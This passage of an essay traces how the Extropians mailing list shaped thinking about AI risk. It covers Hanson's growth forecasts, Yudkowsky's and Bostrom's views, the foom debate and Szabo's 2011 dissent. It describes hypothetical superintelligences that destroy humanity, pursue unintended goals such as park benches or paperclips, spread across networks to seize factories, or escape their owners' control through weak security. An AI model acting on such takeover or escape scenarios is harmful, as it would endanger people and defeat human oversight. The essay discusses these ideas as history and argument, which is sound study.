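Here s is the share of capital used to make more capital, and i is the share of a project's benefits that its investor keeps. Impatience, p, is 3 per cent a year, and population growth, n, is 1.4 per cent. For 1995 Hanson set s at 34 per cent and i at 50 per cent, which gives growth of 3.4 per cent a year. If s rose to 49 per cent and nothing else changed, growth would be 78 per cent a year, because the fraction's denominator would be close to zero.

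The important figure is therefore the ratio of s to i. Hanson estimated it at 13 per cent in 1750, 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. If the trend continued, the ratio would approach 100 per cent near 2150. He thought a single invention was unlikely to bring that date much closer, since it would have to improve even the worst investment that anyone makes. Free electricity, for example, would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

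The estimate depends on a few rough figures, and Hanson called the growth figure for 1750 very crude. A more serious problem is that he assumed future investors would be about as patient as humans and population growth would stay below twice its current rate. Uploads or AIs that could copy themselves might make both assumptions false, so the model leaves out much of what the list's members were arguing about.

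Hanson soon had a faster forecast in another paper, whose first version he finished on 11 September 1998, in the middle of the Vinge discussion. He treated history as a series of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) and asked whether there might be another. When he posted a revision, Hanson (2000) admitted in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that the paper basically predicted a singularity in the next century. In a later version, quoted by Econlib (2008), he wrote that another jump like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times faster. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, wondered how Hanson could reconcile the two papers.

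### Which dangers did they see?

Some members recognized that superhuman machines might kill everyone. In November 1996 David Musick predicted that intelligent machines would be a great benefit at first. He thought they would later see humans as a waste of matter and energy, and destroy them with no more thought than we give to the bacteria we kill by washing our hands. A member who signed himself Max M (not Max More) replied that machines spread across the solar system would develop into different kinds with different goals, and might be too busy fighting one another to bother with us. That is not very reassuring, since a war between machines could kill people too.

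Yudkowsky became less confident. By late December 1996 he admitted that he couldn't disprove that Powers might not be bound by ethics, though he expected a sufficiently intelligent one to question its goals and look for the meaning of life. Hara Ra observed that if you replaced "Powers" with "God", the thread became theology. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know whether a singularity would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, but that he would side with the singularity if it came to a choice. He warned against giving a machine fixed orders, because "serve humans" is useless if the machine can change what "humans" or "serve" means. He wanted the machine to work out the right goals by reason, but conceded that he "could be suicidally wrong" if there is no moral truth for it to find.

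Bostrom came closer to the modern worry. He saw no reason why a superintelligence should drop its goals for nobler ones, and imagined one devoted to turning the universe into as many park benches as possible. He thought people could give a superintelligence unintended values only through a serious mistake, and found it hard to imagine why anybody would build the park bench machine on purpose. Vinge described an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win outright, and each taking growing risks in the final hours. He thought the race might end in extinction.

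In these exchanges, members paid much less attention to prevention. Nobody explained how builders could check a machine's goals before it became too powerful to correct, or how rival states might agree to slow down. Bostrom relied on the builders to avoid a serious mistake, while Yudkowsky expected the machine to discover what was right.

Szabo's known messages from the decade deal with only one danger of this kind, runaway nanotechnology. In the *Extropians Digest* for 9 August 1993, he called the grey goo problem "much-hyped" and said it could arise only from technology far beyond the state of the art. He was more worried that environmentalists would use it as a reason to halt or severely regulate research.

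## How did the list shape later thinking about AI risk, and why did Szabo dissent?

The list influenced later thinking about AI risk mainly through two of its members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Both founded institutes that studied the subject and wrote books that brought it to a wide audience. Szabo had friends in the movement but thought they were wrong. He argued in 2011 that software would remain specialised, that its rapid growth would level off, and that the danger worth studying was poor computer security.

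### From hurrying to warning

In the mid-1990s some people thought the singularity should obviously come as soon as possible. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, expected that a computer network and its human users would together become slightly more inventive than any person. This joint mind would rewrite its own software, spread to every computer on the internet within hours, and gain control of the factories it needed within about three weeks. It would grow into what Clemmensen called S, which might end all human life.

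Clemmensen reasoned that S would be either good or bad. Delaying a bad S would probably be futile, and if S was good, everyone who died during the delay would have died needlessly. This argument works only if nothing people do beforehand affects which kind of S they get. Clemmensen accepted that condition because he thought that either a rival group would finish first while careful builders delayed, or their efforts would make no difference to S. But his conclusion fails even if delay makes S only slightly safer. About one person in a hundred dies each year, so a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of an S that kills everyone by more than about one percentage point.

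Yudkowsky still wanted to hurry when he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He also started SL4, a mailing list for people who already took ideas like the singularity seriously. Some Extropians followed him there. Damien Broderick, who had commented on Vinge in 1998, posted a copy of Clemmensen's 1996 paper to SL4 after Clemmensen wrote in January 2002 that it was lost.

Over the next few years Yudkowsky turned from hastening the singularity to warning about it. The reading list in LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* includes both his early essay "Why Work Toward the Singularity?" and his later paper "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He no longer expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover the right goals for itself, so he thought its builders would have to supply them, a task Clemmensen had dismissed as futile. Yudkowsky called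 a machine with safe goals a "Friendly AI".

Bostrom took an academic route, founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and co-editing *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which included Yudkowsky's paper. He also sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. Wei Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, told members of another mailing list that Bostrom's institute sponsored LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky effectively owned. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* packaged arguments Yudkowsky and others had been making for years, and that it briefly alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Goertzel rejects Yudkowsky's conclusions, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate Yudkowsky's importance.

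It is easier to show that these people knew one another than to show who got which idea from whom. In one small, clear case, Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* credits Bostrom with the word "autopotent", which describes a being with total self-awareness. The "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that kills people because it wants their atoms for paperclips, is harder to trace. Bostrom made it famous, and his 1998 example of park benches illustrates much the same idea, but Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky have both said they may have thought of it first.

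The word "singularity" is even weaker evidence of the Extropians' influence. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a leading AI company, wondered in *Import AI 458* how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity" (Clark, 2026). But by 2026 anyone could have picked up the word without having heard of the Extropians.

### The old members still disagree

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1996 disagreement, arguing on a blog about whether an AI with general intelligence could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky had reasoned from faster hardware in 1996, but now he relied on recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own design and the improved system does so again. He thought a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world this way. Hanson replied in the collected posts that tools do sometimes improve one another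 in a burst, but that such bursts run out.

As in 1996, much depended on how much work each improvement takes compared with the last. They debated again in person in 2011. "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, treated that question as a problem for further research.

Max More's view has hardly changed since he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" in 1998. In "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", published in June 2025, he expected economic, social and organisational obstacles to slow the change. In an August sequel, "The Non-Singular Singularity", he asked whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion. Giulio Prisco used to find the list's timetables unrealistic, but in Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* he said that recent AI had made him far more optimistic about rapid progress.

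More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online on 9 January 2026 to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. Nobody can inspect current language models well enough to know why they do what they do, and he thinks a superintelligence built by such methods would kill everyone. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

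Max More replied that everyone is already dying of old age and that AI could help prevent this. Others favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over Yudkowsky's demand for a method that works the first time. His demand makes sense if the first failure kills everyone, but layers make more sense if early failures are small enough to learn from. The dispute about safeguards therefore depends partly on the old dispute about speed. The reviewer, who openly sides with the optimists, thought the meeting was like an Extropian revival.

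### Szabo's essay "The Singularity"

Szabo published his dissent on his blog, *Unenumerated*, almost certainly in January 2011. In the comments he discussed the writer Timothy B. Lee's post on copying the brain, which Khan (2011) linked to in *Around the Web* on 18 January. Szabo said he usually let such disagreements slide, but a number of his friends had become wrapped up in the movement.

Szabo began by conceding that computers had been helping to improve their successors since the first compilers and circuit design programs, and that this might make the economy grow faster. But he called "the Singularity" incoherent and basically religious, as well as a good way to sell AI research to investors who like long odds.

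Szabo's charge of incoherence is the weakest part of the essay. He pointed out that if a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, then the stock market is always one. But Yudkowsky had distinguished three meanings of the word in 2007, which *FAI FAQ draft* lists as intelligence explosion, event horizon and accelerating change. The word is ambiguous, but people can still argue clearly about each meaning. Szabo's stronger arguments concern the intelligence explosion.

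Szabo argued that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-curve as it meets a limit. Computing needs particles, and because nothing travels faster than light, the region of space we can draw them from grows at most with the cube of time. Doubling the time gives us at most eight times as many particles, so exponential growth in computing would eventually need more than we could reach.

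The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that the physical limit is so high that it might as well be infinite. Szabo answered that practical limits come much sooner, and that processor speeds had already almost stopped rising. He was right about processors, but an S-curve can still be very steep in the middle. A ceiling of a trillion times today's computing power would leave room for about forty more doublings, or eighty years of growth at one doubling every two years. The philosopher David Thorstad's later academic case against the singularity hypothesis, which Riley Harris has summarised, also relies on limits to growth. Neither argument shows that growth will stop before machines surpass people.

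Szabo expected software to become extremely specialised, like labour in a modern economy. Machines had taken over intellectual work piece by piece, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. He wrote that even if general intelligence existed, specialised machines would soundly beat it in the market. He called computers "hyperidiot/hypersavant aliens", a phrase close to the "idiot-savant alien software" of his 1993 message to the list. The similarity is the best evidence that one of his later views on AI went back to his Extropian years.

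**Machines can't practise on the real world.** Szabo had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, score them, and vary the best ones to make the next generation. To score a design, the computer has to simulate its performance, which is fairly easy for an electronic circuit and nearly impossible for a society. He estimated that John Koza, a pioneer of the method, had found about twenty useful inventions in twenty years, mostly in electronics.

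The same problem affects programs designed to improve themselves. To find out whether a change makes a program better at making later improvements, you have to let the program make those improvements, which takes as long as the process you hoped to shorten. Szabo concluded that runaway self-improvement would not happen. But a designer could use shorter tests as a guide, just as a school can judge its teaching without following its students for forty years.

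He also thought people and computers were very bad at exchanging information. He wrote that a computer could store all of Wikipedia, but almost all of it would be "nearly meaningless" to the machine.

### Could a general learner use the tools?

The exchange with Gwern began with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No real computer can run it. Szabo pointed out that the running time of even a time-limited version grows exponentially with the size of the environment. A program that starts with some knowledge of its task can be far faster.

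Gwern accepted that specialised programs would be better at their own tasks, but thought this was irrelevant. Humans are slow general learners too. They understand very little of what happens inside a computer, yet they use one profitably by trying things and keeping what works. A machine could do the same, so it would only need to earn more than it cost to run, even if specialised tools outperformed it.

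Szabo replied that people are not really general learners. They are born with many special-purpose methods and acquire more from parents, school and work, so they start far ahead of a program that has to learn everything from raw data. This is a good answer to anybody who proposes to build AIXI, but a much weaker one to Gwern, because it does not rule out a machine that acquires a broad collection of skills more efficiently, perhaps by learning from people who already have them.

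Another commenter, Emile, worried about Szabo's own forecast. If specialised machines ended up doing nearly all valuable work, people might be displaced as horses were. Szabo answered that horses lost out because they owned nothing. People, he said, would own the machines and could live on the income, like heirs to a trust fund. Those without shares could earn money from work that customers want a human to do, such as sport or manicures.

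Szabo admitted that his argument assumed owners would keep control of their machines, and that some had already lost control through poor security, which he called "the real issue". He dismissed questions about an AI's goals as hopelessly vague or too anthropomorphic, and expected the real threat to come from malware that specialised in breaking security.

His remedy was cryptography. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Szabo argued that if such functions exist, no computer can break a cipher built properly on them, regardless of how clever its software is or what its goals are. He hoped that engineers could make the rest of computing as secure.

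Most security is imperfect. An intruder who can't break a cipher may find a bug in the program around it or trick the person who holds the key. Szabo's own 1996 lockbox was safe only if breaking in cost more than the contents were worth. If clever software cuts the cost of a break-in from £80 to £8, a box holding £50 is no longer safe. An intruder's intelligence therefore matters wherever security is imperfect, and its goals matter because they determine which boxes it wants to open.

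### Pascal's scams

A commenter named Zach K objected that a hostile AI would be so bad that even a very small chance of one deserved attention. Szabo replied that a probability someone guesses at 1 per cent could almost as easily be a millionth of that. In 2012 he developed this answer into an essay on "Pascal's scams", which he defined as movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable events with enormous consequences. *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a LessWrong post linking to the essay, reported that Szabo had confirmed he meant believers in the singularity, and that he included Hanson.

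The essay, reposted in *Probability* (2013), begins with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which by a simple calculation is worth $1 million of effort. But the evidence behind such estimates is usually so poor that nobody can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1 billion, and at 1 in 1 billion the same prize is worth only $1 of effort.

Szabo's conclusion doesn't follow from these figures alone. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the average chance is about 1 in 2,000 and the prize is still worth $500,000 of effort. To get a lower value, he also has to claim that nearly all such stories belong at the improbable end. If only one in 10,000 deserves the higher figure, the value falls to about $100. He made this claim in his reply to Zach K, arguing that people can invent endless disasters that physics doesn't rule out.

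He also wrote that when evidence is poor, new evidence is as likely to divide the probability by some factor as to multiply it by the same factor. If the factor is ten, a 1 in 1,000 chance becomes either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, which average about 1 in 200. Anyone who expects this should raise their estimate to 1 in 200 now. For 1 in 1,000 to be right today, a fall has to be ten times as likely as a rise. Szabo added that a fall is more likely, because human imagination and bias inflate the first guess. That supports his prediction that most alarming ideas will look less likely on inspection, but it isn't a reason to ignore them before inspecting them.

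On LessWrong, one reader objected that the Singularity Institute didn't rely on tiny probabilities, since it thought disaster quite likely. Another replied that the case for donating also depended on the institute's work making a difference, which seemed very improbable. A third said that not knowing whether Friendly AI was possible was different from having evidence that it was impossible. We know from physics that a perpetual motion machine will fail, but nothing comparable was known about Friendly AI.

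When the essay circulated again in July 2025, a commenter in *Pascal's Scams (2012)* (2025) described a friend who kept his bike partly across a fire exit because an inspection on any given day was unlikely. The inspector comes once a year, so if the bike is there 99 per cent of the time, a fine is almost certain. This is a fair warning about small risks that people take repeatedly, but Szabo was writing about cases where nobody can find out the odds, and the friend could have found out how often the inspector came.

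### Szabo's claims in 2026

Szabo's expectation that specialised programs would beat general ones has fared badly. In November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers everyday questions. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A general system found the proof with a person's guidance, and a specialised tool checked it. This is much closer to what Gwern described than to what Szabo expected.

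Calling Claude a bundle of special skills, as Szabo called the human mind, could defend his forecast about the market, but only by making the forecast impossible to disprove. Any successful general system would then count as a bundle of specialists.

His argument about simulation holds up better. He expected machines to improve most where a computer could test their attempts accurately. Mathematics suits this very well, since Lean can check a proof without simulating anything in the outside world. But he was wrong about text, because language models acquire much of their ability from the kind of writing he thought computers could hardly use.

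Szabo's emphasis on security still makes sense. Companies now let language models run programs and use the internet, and an owner can limit the damage from a misbehaving model by restricting what it can reach. But these models are general-purpose, whereas Szabo expected specialised malware. A model also needs some access to do useful work, and what it does with that access depends partly on its goals, which Szabo wanted to leave out.

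Szabo has made no known statement about AI since 2023, although he still argues in public about other topics. Fortune (2025) named him among the prominent partisans in a bitter dispute over Bitcoin's software. In the last comment under "The Singularity", a reader asks whether Google DeepMind's advances have made him reconsider, and no one has replied.
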